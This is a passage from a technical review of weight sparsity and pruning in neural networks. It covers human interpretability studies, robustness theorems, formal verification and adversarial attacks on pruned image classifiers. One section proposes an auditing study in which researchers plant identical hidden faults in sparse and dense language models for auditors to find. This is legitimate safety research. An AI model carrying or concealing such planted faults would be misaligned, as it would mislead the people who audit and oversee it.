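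The dense network scored 91.0% on average across ten kinds of map, and the pruned copies scored 96.6%. Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer scored only 91.5%, so making it easier to see which features matter did little to show where in the photo the evidence was. The faster version of SPADE scored 94.3%. It also improved most of the maps on ordinary photos by standard automated scores, but made some worse.

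An emoji is an unusually convenient fault to study, because nearly all the evidence for the wrong answer is in one small patch. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also used such patches to choose how much to prune each layer, although they checked the settings on other patches and on photos without patches.

Scores depended heavily on which image the network was pruned for. In a separate comparison, the dense network scored 90.1% and copies pruned for the photo itself scored 95.6%. Copies pruned for a different random photo scored 59.3%, and those pruned for 10,240 random photos scored 56.0%, little better than chance. This pruning is severe and has no recovery finetuning, so ordinary pruned models may not do this badly. But the comparison shows that removing connections can ruin an explanation unless the remaining ones are those that matter for the input.

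For the human study, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used 100 photos that a normal ResNet-50 had misclassified. In each task, volunteers saw a computer-generated picture of what most strongly activates the neuron for either the correct class or the wrongly predicted one. They also saw two regions of the photo, one relevant to each class, and had to decide which region activated the neuron or decline to answer. The 24 volunteers completed 746 tasks.

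| Result | Picture from dense network | Picture from pruned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right region | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Chose the wrong region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Declined to answer | 22.9% | 12.6% |

Slightly more than half of the 13-point gain came from people declining to answer less often. Among those who did answer, the share who were right rose from 73.6% to 79.9%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Both regions came from the same photo, so a picture that only resembled the photo as a whole would not have revealed the answer.

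The researchers took the "right" region from another attribution method, Score-CAM, which can itself be wrong, but they ran it on the dense network, so the pruned copies were not judged against their own output. The participants never had to predict the model's answer or fix its error. An explanation made this way also covers only one image, so someone would have to compare many of them to predict how the model behaves in general.

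### Predicting a model without noticing its mistakes

The most thorough experiments on how people use simple models did not involve neural networks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see its weights. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions of the model almost always gave the same price. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

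People were much better at predicting what price the model would give an apartment when the model used two facts and showed its weights. The reported test statistics imply that their errors were smaller by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. Yet they followed this model's advice no more closely than that of the eight-fact model with hidden weights, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its price.

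The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to see whether people would notice the model's mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. The table shows how much closer people's own estimates were to that price when they could see the weights. These effect sizes, too, come from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants in total | Change to the design | Effect of seeing the weights (standard deviations) |
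|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated the price before seeing the model | 0.01, not significant |
| 4, without a warning | 800, including those warned | No request to predict the model's price | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | as above | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00, not significant |

Seeing the weights made people somewhat worse at correcting the mistake, unless they had first formed their own view or been warned about the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. That the warning helped fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a warning would also help people who had noticed the layout but trusted the model too much.

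The researchers themselves used the weights much more effectively. They designed the unusual apartment after seeing that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. Gao and colleagues worked out from the bracket circuit which lists would fool their language model. An auditor who studies a model in advance may therefore benefit from transparency even though someone who checks its answers one by one does not.

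There are several reasons why these results might not carry over to sparse neural networks:

- The linear model's inputs have plain meanings, and anyone can calculate its answer from two weights. A neural network has many layers, and someone has to work out what its features mean before using them.
- Even the eight-fact model is tiny. A dense network may be so much harder to follow that sparsity makes a bigger difference.
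- The participants were members of the public with a few minutes for each part of the task. A professional auditor would have more time and could run experiments on the model.

Distraction could also be worse in a network, since even a sparse one has far more than eight weights to look at. The best kind of explanation probably also depends on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations using simulated users and checked some of the results with real people. Sparse explanations worked best for predicting a model's output when users could do only limited mental work, while faithful explanations worked best for spotting whether the model used a forbidden input.

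### The missing test of auditors

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a study of whether auditors do better with a weight-sparse model than with a dense one. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they explained, but did not time anyone on a dense model or ask outsiders to use the results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used an automatic method, not people, to score their explanations of single weights.

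Two recent studies with people concern activation sparsity. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), participants rated whether neurons and sparse autoencoder features were interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". These ratings do not show whether participants could use a feature for anything. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gave 21 people a harder task, which was to work out what a feature responds to and then predict its activation on other images. It covered only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, and took people 25 minutes on average.

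In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts a tool for looking inside ordinary language models and moving activations from one prompt to another. A study of 61 people compared it with an existing teaching tool, but the results on what participants learned were inconclusive. In an earlier workshop, philosophy students found interesting behaviour inside a model but struggled to design experiments to test whether it was general. This suggests that auditors would need training in designing experiments as well as a readable model.

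Barez and colleagues recommend asking people to predict a model's behaviour, identify the cause of an error and propose a fix, each with and without an explanation. To apply this to weight sparsity, researchers could train a sparse and a dense model on the same text until they predict it equally well, then plant the same hidden faults in both, such as closing a list wrongly when a certain comment appears. They would need to check that the faults are equally strong in both models. Some models should have no planted fault, so that participants are penalised for false alarms.

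Each auditor would get one of the models at random, either with access to its internals or with only the ability to try prompts. If $p$ is the share of faults that a group finds, the benefit of sparsity is

$$(p_{\text{sparse, inside}} - p_{\text{sparse, prompts}}) - (p_{\text{dense, inside}} - p_{\text{dense, prompts}}).$$

This controls for any difference in how easy the faults are to find without looking inside the models. Auditors of the dense model should have the best available tools, including sparse autoencoders, because they would use these in practice. For the repair task, researchers would have to check that a fix works on new prompts and leaves other behaviour intact. Adding a pruned model and a dense model retrained in the same way would show whether ordinary pruning gives any of the same benefit.

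Such a study would need about 200 independent attempts in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point benefit. At one day per attempt, that is 800 working days, so researchers would probably have to start with faults that people can find in an hour or two.

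## Theorems and formal verification

Attack experiments can only partly test whether sparse networks are harder to fool, because a model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Some researchers have therefore proved limits on how much a sparse network can magnify a change in its input. Others have used sparsity to speed up programs that check every permitted change to an image. The theorems on magnification seem to conflict, mostly because researchers hold different things fixed. The evidence that sparsity speeds up checking is more consistent.

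### Margin and sensitivity

To change a classifier's answer, an attacker has to close the margin by which the right class outscores the others. Robustness therefore depends on that margin and on how quickly a change in the input can shrink it, a rate that the Lipschitz constant limits.

Let $g_y(x)$ be the score of the right class for input $x$, $g_k(x)$ the score of another class, and $L_k$ the Lipschitz constant of the difference between them. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, restate a standard guarantee that the answer stays the same for any change $\delta$ with

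$$\|\delta\| < \min_{k \neq y} \frac{g_y(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k}.$$

If the correct class leads by 6 points and a change of size 1 can cut the lead by at most 3, then no change smaller than 2 can alter the answer. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, which might alter it.

A low Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a model harder to fool. If we halve all the weights and biases in the last layer, the constant halves, but so does every margin, and the model is as easy to fool as before.

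Pruning can change the margin and the constant by different amounts. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right class leads by $3x_1 + x_2$. An attacker who can shift each number by up to $\epsilon$ can cut this lead by $4\epsilon$. If we prune the smaller weight, the lead becomes $3x_1$ and the attacker can cut it by only $3\epsilon$. The table shows the effect on two inputs that the model classifies correctly.

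| Input | Lead before | Safe up to | Lead after pruning | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1.25 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

Pruning lowered the Lipschitz constant from 4 to 3 in both cases, but it made the first input easier to attack and the second harder. The pruned weight had contributed to the right answer on the first input and counted against it on the second.

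### Two ways to measure a change

The Lipschitz constant also depends on how we measure a change. Image researchers often limit the change to each pixel separately, as in the 8/255 budget. If we likewise measure the change in a layer's output by the largest change in any one value, the layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest absolute row sum, which is the largest total of the absolute values of the weights in any one row, so setting a weight to zero can never raise it.

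Other researchers limit the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The layer's constant is then its spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch any input. Pruning can raise the spectral norm. For example, take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pruning leaves the largest row sum at 2 but raises the spectral norm from 1.41 to 1.62. For example, an attacker might add 1 to both inputs, a change of length 1.41. In the original layer, the outputs change by 2 and 0, because the weight that is later pruned cancels the other input's effect on the second output. In the pruned layer, the outputs change by 2 and 1, so the length of the output change grows from 2 to 2.24.

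In a network with several layers, pruning can remove such protection however we measure the change. Suppose one input feeds two identical neurons and the next layer subtracts one neuron's signal from the other's. The output is always zero, so no attack can change it. If we prune one of the connections in the second layer, the output changes with the input whenever the input is positive, and the Lipschitz constant rises from 0 to 1.

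Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical, so researchers often multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper limit. This limit can fall while the true constant rises, as in the example with two neurons, where the product of the row-sum norms falls from 2 to 1.

### Strength concentrated in a few directions

In the 2 × 2 example, pruning happened to remove a protective weight. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic danger. It studies structured compressibility, in which a few parts of a layer account for most of its strength, so engineers could remove the rest with little effect. The parts may be rows, each holding one neuron's weights, or singular values, the amounts by which the layer stretches inputs in different perpendicular directions.

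They measure a layer's overall strength by its Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Compare two layers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{2} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two layers each take two inputs and have a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{2}$. The first doesn't stretch any input, so its spectral norm is 1. The second ignores one input and multiplies the other by about 1.41. The second layer is easier to compress because it has only one nonzero weight, but an attacker who changes the input it uses can change its output more than the same change would affect the first layer's.

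The theorem makes this precise for a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs. Suppose that we keep only its $k$ largest singular values. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of their total that we lose, and let $\beta$ be the relative drop from the largest value to the $k$-th largest. Barsbey and colleagues prove that

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \;\le\; \|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\;\|W\|_F,$$

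where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm. Both limits rise when fewer directions dominate (a smaller $k$) or when the rest matter less (a smaller $\epsilon$). The upper limit also rises when one direction is much stronger than the other dominant ones (a larger $\beta$).

For the first layer above, $k = 2$ and both limits equal 1, which is the exact answer. For the second, $k = 1$ and the limits are 1.41 and 2, while the true norm is 1.41. Barsbey and colleagues build their later results on the upper limit, but the lower limit supports their argument better, because the norm can stay the same when the upper limit rises but is forced up when the lower limit does.

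They prove a similar upper limit for rows, which governs attacks that limit the change to each pixel:

$$\|W\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\epsilon_r}{k_\nu}\;\|W\|_F.$$

Here $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute row sum, $k_\nu$ is the number of dominant rows, and $k_r$ is the number of dominant weights within each row. The remaining symbols have the same meanings as before, applied to the rows or to the weights within a row. The limit rises when a layer's strength is concentrated in fewer dominant rows, or neurons, but falls when zeros scattered among each neuron's weights leave fewer dominant weights per row.

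To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the limits for its layers and correct for how well the layers line up. If the first layer stretches a change in a direction that the second layer ignores, the change disappears. The correction is at most 1 and reduces the product in such cases. For a classifier with two classes, they then show that

$$F^{\text{adv}} \le F + \delta\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|,$$

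where $F$ is the average error on ordinary inputs, $F^{\text{adv}}$ is the average error under attack, $\delta$ is the attacker's budget, $\hat{L}$ is the limit on the Lipschitz constant of all but the last layer, and $\|C\|$ is the size of the last layer's weights.

The formula, which gives an upper limit on the damage attacks can cause, was tested on small networks that had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The limit was about ten times the damage that attacks caused, so it is too loose to certify a model. But across networks with different degrees of compressibility, the limit and the damage had a correlation of 0.947, which makes the formula much more useful for ranking these networks by their vulnerability to attack.

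### Tests of compressible models

Barsbey and colleagues tested the mechanism in a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. They added a training penalty that concentrates the layer's strength in a few singular values, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also lined up more closely with the strongest directions, as the theory predicts. In one example, PGD, which follows the slope of the model's error, settled on the strongest direction within six steps. An attack with access only to the model's scores also found such directions, but took about 200 steps.

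The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks and transformers. The table shows the results of finetuning two existing vision transformers with a penalty that concentrates strength in fewer neurons. ViT classified the small photos of CIFAR-10, and Swin read house numbers. The attacker's budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

| Strength of penalty | ViT: accuracy | ViT: under attack | Swin: accuracy | Swin: under attack |
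|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

With the strongest penalty, Swin lost 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy and 30 points of accuracy under attack. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would think the penalty did almost no harm. The losses came from training the models to be easy to prune, before any pruning took place.

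Barsbey and colleagues trained an image classifier on batches in which half the images were adversarial examples, then tested it with the full attack budget. This training made the model more robust overall, but more compressible versions were still less robust than less compressible ones, by a relative amount similar to that seen without adversarial training.

The weakness also carries over to new tasks. The researchers trained a network on 100 kinds of object, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the easier the new classifier was to attack. This matters because developers often build on models that others have trained.

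Another possible explanation is that the penalty simply makes some weights larger. To test this, the researchers compared compressible networks with ordinary ones whose weights they had scaled up. Both became easier to attack one image at a time, but only the compressible networks became vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single pattern fools the model when added to many images. Such a pattern works only if the model is sensitive to the same direction for almost every input, and a few dominant neurons or singular values provide that direction. Conversely, networks trained to resist universal patterns spread their strength more evenly among their dominant filters.

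Barsbey and colleagues also pruned whole filters from adversarially trained models. The model trained to be compressible never had higher accuracy than the unpruned ordinary model, with or without an attack, at any level of pruning. But as they removed more filters, the ordinary model deteriorated much faster, so a developer who has to prune heavily may do better with the compressible model. Two improvements based on the theory also worked: removing a similar share of each layer's strength instead of the same share of its filters, and discouraging a few filters from becoming much stronger than the rest.

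These results mostly concern removing whole neurons, filters or directions. When the researchers added a penalty that creates scattered zeros, it could offset the harm from dominant neurons under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, as their formula predicts, but it did not offset the harm from dominant singular values. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect weight-sparse models with scattered zeros, such as those of Gao and colleagues, to be especially fragile.

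Many of the experiments also deliberately hold the overall magnitude of the weights fixed. Ordinary methods for making a network compressible usually shrink the weights as well, which should help robustness. With one such method, robustness rose slightly under a weak penalty and fell only under a stronger one. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that practical compression can help and harm a model at the same time.

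### What "pruning cannot hurt" covers

A theorem from October 2025 seems to contradict all this. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. An attacker slightly changes what the agent observes at each step, such as the reported angle of a robot's leg, but not the robot itself, so the agent acts on false information.

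Let $V$ be the total reward that the agent expects without an attack, with later rewards counting for less, and $\tilde{V}$ the total under the worst possible attack. Pedley and colleagues prove that

$$V - \tilde{V} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde{L}\, \varepsilon, \qquad \tilde{L} = \prod_{\ell} \min\left\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1 \|W_\ell\|_\infty}\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rewards and how much later ones count, and $c$ depends on how the agent chooses its actions. The product runs over the layers $\ell$ of the network, and $\|W_\ell\|_1$ is the largest absolute column sum. (This version of the formula applies to common activation functions such as ReLU, which never magnify a change.)

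Pruning cannot raise this limit, because every quantity in $\tilde{L}$ depends only on the absolute sizes of the weights and grows with them. Setting a weight to zero therefore either lowers $\tilde{L}$ or leaves it unchanged.

The theorem proves that pruning cannot worsen the limit. It doesn't prove that pruning never makes the agent less robust, although Pedley and colleagues claim this in their abstract. In the 2 × 2 layer from earlier, replacing −1 by 0 lowers the layer's contribution to $\tilde{L}$ from 2 to 1.73 but raises the most the layer can stretch an input from 1.41 to 1.62. Pedley and colleagues also derive a more accurate local limit, which they acknowledge can rise after pruning.

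The theorem applies only when pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Later training can enlarge the remaining weights and undo the improvement. The theorem also requires the agent to choose its actions either with a fixed amount of random noise or from a list of options with calculated probabilities.

This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Barsbey and colleagues. If we prune one weight from the layer that leaves both its inputs unchanged, the layer's spectral norm stays at 1. The norm reaches 1.41 only if the surviving weight then grows from 1 to 1.41, which restores the layer's original strength. Pedley and colleagues rule out such growth, while Barsbey and colleagues study networks with the same strength concentrated in fewer places. Recovery finetuning can move a pruned model from the first case towards the second.

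The guarantee also doesn't measure how well the agent performs. If we remove every weight, the limit falls to zero, because an agent that ignores its observations cannot be misled by them. Pedley and colleagues therefore prove a second result that includes the reward lost through pruning. This loss can grow as pruning removes more or larger weights, so the best amount of pruning is a compromise between robustness and reward.

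The limit is probably too loose to guarantee anything about the agents they trained. In their experiments, each reward counts 1% less than the one a step earlier, which makes $\alpha$ about 19,800 times the largest possible reward per step. No attack could reduce the agent's total discounted reward by more than 200 times that maximum, so the limit is informative only if $c\tilde{L}\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. With the noise level they used and their smallest attack budget, the network would have to shrink every change in its input at least twentyfold, which would leave the agent hardly able to respond to what it observes.

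The experiments are separate evidence, with mixed results. Pedley and colleagues pruned agents during training on three simulated robots and compared them with unpruned agents that had the same defence against attacks. They picked the amount of pruning that gave the best balance of ordinary and attacked performance. With magnitude pruning, the chosen amount was 30% for a hopping robot, 70% for a walking one and 90% for a running one, and the average score under attack rose by 23% to 26%. But picking the best level after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Results also varied widely between training runs. In 7 of 12 combinations of robot and pruning method, the worst of the five runs scored below the unpruned baseline. For the walking robot with magnitude pruning, the worst run scored about half the baseline.

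### Sparse input features

A tighter guarantee is possible when the classifier is simple. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) reduce each image to 100 to 200 numbers, then classify those numbers. The standard method for this reduction, principal component analysis (PCA), computes each number as a weighted sum of all the pixels. A sparse version uses only about 5% of the pixels for each number.

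If the classifier after this step is linear, the guarantee is exact. Let $W$ contain the weights on the pixels, let $u$ contain the classifier's weights on the resulting numbers, and let $m(x)$ be the margin for image $x$. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot change the answer as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1},$$

where $\|W^\top u\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights that the pixels end up with. With a larger $\varepsilon$, an attack exists, provided that pixels may take any value.

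Sparse features can make this sum much smaller. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. In both versions of PCA, the squares of each number's weights add up to 1. If the weights are spread evenly over all the pixels, each is $1/\sqrt{784} = 1/28$, and their sum is 28. If they are spread evenly over only 5% of the pixels, about 39, their sum is about 6.2. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.1 can therefore move the dense number by 2.8 but the sparse one by only 0.62.

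The advantage of sparse features also depends on the margin. If the difference between two classes is also spread evenly over the whole image, a sparse feature reduces that difference in the same proportion as the attacker's effect, and the advantage disappears. Sparse features help when the useful information is concentrated in fewer pixels than the attacker can change. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the margin and report that margins remained competitive in their experiments.

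Their argument is weaker for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, because sparsity does not lower the spectral norm of $W$, although they suggest it does. Ordinary PCA uses perpendicular rows of length 1, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. The sparse version's rows also have length 1 but need not be perpendicular, so its spectral norm is at least 1. Sparsity can still help with a particular classifier, but not by making $W$ less sensitive in the worst case.

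The experiments used a small neural network instead of the linear classifier, so the exact guarantee no longer applied. On MNIST, when a simple attack could change each pixel by 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The difference was smaller for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, especially when the changes were small. Steunou and colleagues tested only digits and greyscale photos of aeroplanes and frogs, and they made only the first step sparse. The results therefore support choosing a few informative pixels, but they don't show that pruning later layers would help.

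### Moderate and extreme sparsity

Feng and colleagues propose that pruning can make a network more or less robust to attack, depending on how sparse it becomes. Moderate pruning tends to lower the Lipschitz constant, which improves robustness, but extreme pruning reduces robustness by making layers ill-conditioned.

The condition number of a layer is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Suppose a layer leaves its first input unchanged and multiplies its second by 0.01, so its condition number is 100. An image has a signal of 1 in the second input and nothing in the first. An attacker adds 0.05 to the first input, which is 5% of the signal. After the layer, the attacker's change is still 0.05, but the signal for the right answer has shrunk to 0.01, so the change is now five times the signal. A high condition number can therefore reduce the margin even when the Lipschitz constant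 is low.

When pruning removes every connection to an input or from a neuron, the smallest singular value of the layer's weight matrix can fall to zero, making the condition number infinite. This is harmful only if the layer has suppressed something useful. A layer with no connections to an irrelevant corner of the image can also have an infinite condition number, but an attacker gains nothing by changing that corner.

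Feng and colleagues offer a theorem to connect these quantities, but it adds little. They show that $L/(2\|W\|)$ is at most the condition number, and infer that the condition number must rise sharply as pruning shrinks $\|W\|$. But their proof treats the network as a single matrix, and pruning a single matrix lowers $L$ along with $\|W\|$, so $L/(2\|W\|)$ stays below 1. Condition numbers are never less than 1, so the inequality holds at every level of sparsity, whether or not the condition number rises.

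Their experiments are more informative. They trained sparse image classifiers with a penalty meant to keep condition numbers low, then attacked them with AutoAttack. Without the penalty, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.9% at 90% sparsity to 45.6% at 95%. With the penalty, it fell only from 54.1% to 53.5%. The penalty helped more at the higher sparsity, as the theory predicts.

However, the penalty acts on each layer's Frobenius norm, not its condition number. Halving all the weights in a layer lowers the penalty but leaves the condition number unchanged. Condition numbers did stay lower during training with this method, but smaller weights could explain some or all of the gain.

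The evidence that moderate sparsity helps is also limited. In one comparison, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% without pruning to 72.8% at 90% sparsity with the method Feng and colleagues designed, but fell with both older methods. Feng and colleagues also report 57.6% elsewhere for the same network, sparsity and kind of attack, perhaps because they trained the network differently. So a well-designed method may make a sparse network more robust, but it doesn't follow that ordinary pruning will.

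### Proving that no attack exists

Bounds on the Lipschitz constant are often loose because they cover every input. Formal verification instead means trying to prove, for a single image, that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. If the proof succeeds, no attack limited to those changes can work on that image, even one that nobody has invented yet.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, explain why verification is slow. Most neurons in such networks have a ReLU, so each is either on, passing its sum along unchanged, or off, outputting zero. If we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard program can find the worst permitted change exactly. But a change to the image may switch some neurons on or off, and the verifier has to consider both cases for each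 of these undecided neurons. With 10 undecided neurons there are up to 1,024 combinations, and with 20 there are up to $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Good verifiers rule out many combinations early, but the time can still grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons.

Sparse weights leave fewer terms in the formulas, so each case takes less time to check. They may also leave fewer neurons undecided. For example, the earlier neuron, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, might have a sum of 0.2 on the original image. If the attacker can shift each input by up to 0.5, the sum can move by 0.3 in either direction, from −0.1 to 0.5, so the neuron is undecided. Without the larger weight, the sum could move by only 0.05. If it stayed near 0.2, the neuron would always be on, and the verifier would have one case to consider instead of two. But removing the weight also changes the sum, and could bring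 it closer to zero. A neuron's distance from zero matters here in the same way as the margin does for the whole network.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They added one technique at a time, so each row of the table also includes the techniques in the rows above it.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Average time per image |
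|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |
| Neurons that are nearly always on or off simplified | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Penalty on undecided neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 seconds |

The verifier had an hour per image for the first row and two minutes for the others. The first row also covers only 100 images, because checking all 10,000 would have taken too long. Most of the improvement came from the penalty on absolute weights, which encourages sparsity during training. Setting the smallest weights to zero then let the verifier prove another 7% of images robust and nearly halved the verification time.

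These figures show that sparse networks are easier to verify, not that they are more robust. The 19% figure is low because the verifier usually ran out of time, not because it found successful attacks on the other 81%. The difference between verifiability and robustness is clearer on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. When Xiao and colleagues added the penalty on undecided neurons to an already sparse network, the share of images proved robust rose from 7.1% to 20.3%. But the share that survived PGD fell from 31.3% to 26.8%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. The true robust accuracy lies between the proved share and the share that survived the attack, so the penalty narrowed the possible range from 7.1–31.3% to 20.3–26.8%, but it may also have made the model less robust.

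Training a network to be robust can also make it sparser. In a linear classifier, an attack that can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount can reduce the margin by at most that amount times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore discourages large absolute weights, much like the penalty in the second row of the table, and such penalties tend to push weights to zero. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training produced sparser layers in deeper networks too. A robust network's sparsity may therefore be a result of its training and not the reason it is robust.

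*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) tested pruning more directly, using a verifier that splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates limits for each. Pruning generally increased the share of images the verifier could prove robust. It also tightened the calculated limits and made it easier to split undecided neurons into cases. Some pruned networks matched the original dense ones in both ordinary accuracy and the share of images proved robust. The explanation is again that more neurons stay either on or off under all permitted changes to the image.

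This evidence comes from image classifiers and doesn't transfer easily to language models, where the permitted changes are harder to define. The two edits that fooled the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, adding a comment and lengthening a list, are not small changes to a fixed set of numbers. Someone would have to specify which edits count before a verifier could start. Even if each of 20 words could only be kept or replaced with one synonym, there would again be 1,048,576 versions of the text to check.

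## Attacks on pruned image classifiers

Formal verification is practical mainly for small networks, so most evidence about larger pruned classifiers comes from attacking them. Some researchers prune a classifier trained only on unaltered images and test whether it becomes harder to fool. Others prune a classifier made robust by adversarial training and test how much of that robustness it keeps.

Before pruning, a competent attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 fools an ordinary classifier on nearly every image, while an adversarially trained ResNet-18 still classifies almost half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Pruning might slightly help the ordinary classifier and slightly harm the robust one, but the robust one would still be much safer.

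### Pruning ordinary classifiers

*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo and colleagues, 2018) reported an early positive result. According to *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021), Guo and colleagues removed the smallest weights from four ordinary classifiers and ran four attacks. The sparse networks were consistently more robust than the dense ones to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. But the experiment covered only one perturbation budget and one pruning method, so it doesn't support a general claim.

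Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed pruning as a defence. They removed filters, layers or both from networks trained on CIFAR-10, finetuned the pruned networks on unaltered images, and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. The table shows the change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
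|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG-16 | −2.21 | – | – |

The best rule for choosing filters raised the gain for ResNet-56 to 4.29 points. These are small improvements on a very low base. For example, removing 10% of the filters raised accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 25.3%, so the pruned network still got about three images in four wrong. The details of retraining mattered about as much as pruning did. When Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned network from scratch, it gained 3.64 points with the usual amount of training and only 1.64 with twice as much.

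Merkle and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests, with nine pruning methods, four networks and three kinds of attack. They retrained each network after every round of pruning and attacked that exact model. The table shows the results of PGD attacks on a ResNet-18 that sorts photos into ten classes, after magnitude pruning across the whole network.

| Weights removed | No attack | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
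|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 68.5% | 55.2% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 69.5% | 56.9% | 37.7% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 69.5% | 56.3% | 34.7% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 62.7% | 42.8% | 15.8% |

Removing half the weights raised accuracy under attack by up to three percentage points, or about eight of the 256 test images. At 93.75% sparsity, accuracy on unaltered images was still slightly higher than before pruning, but accuracy at the largest attack budget had fallen by more than half.

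The results were similar when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. With up to 170 changed pixels, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 31.0% at 50% sparsity and fell to 10.2% at 93.75%. Under attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, however, some networks with whole filters removed beat the unpruned network even after heavy pruning, a result Merkle and colleagues could not explain.

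They describe lightly pruned models as "sweet spots" that are smaller than the unpruned network and no easier to fool. That seems a fair reading, but it doesn't make pruning a defence. PGD attacks fooled the unpruned network on most images at the largest budget tested, which was only an eighth of the usual one.

### How a weak attack misleads

FGSM changes an image $x$ with label $y$ to

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big).$$

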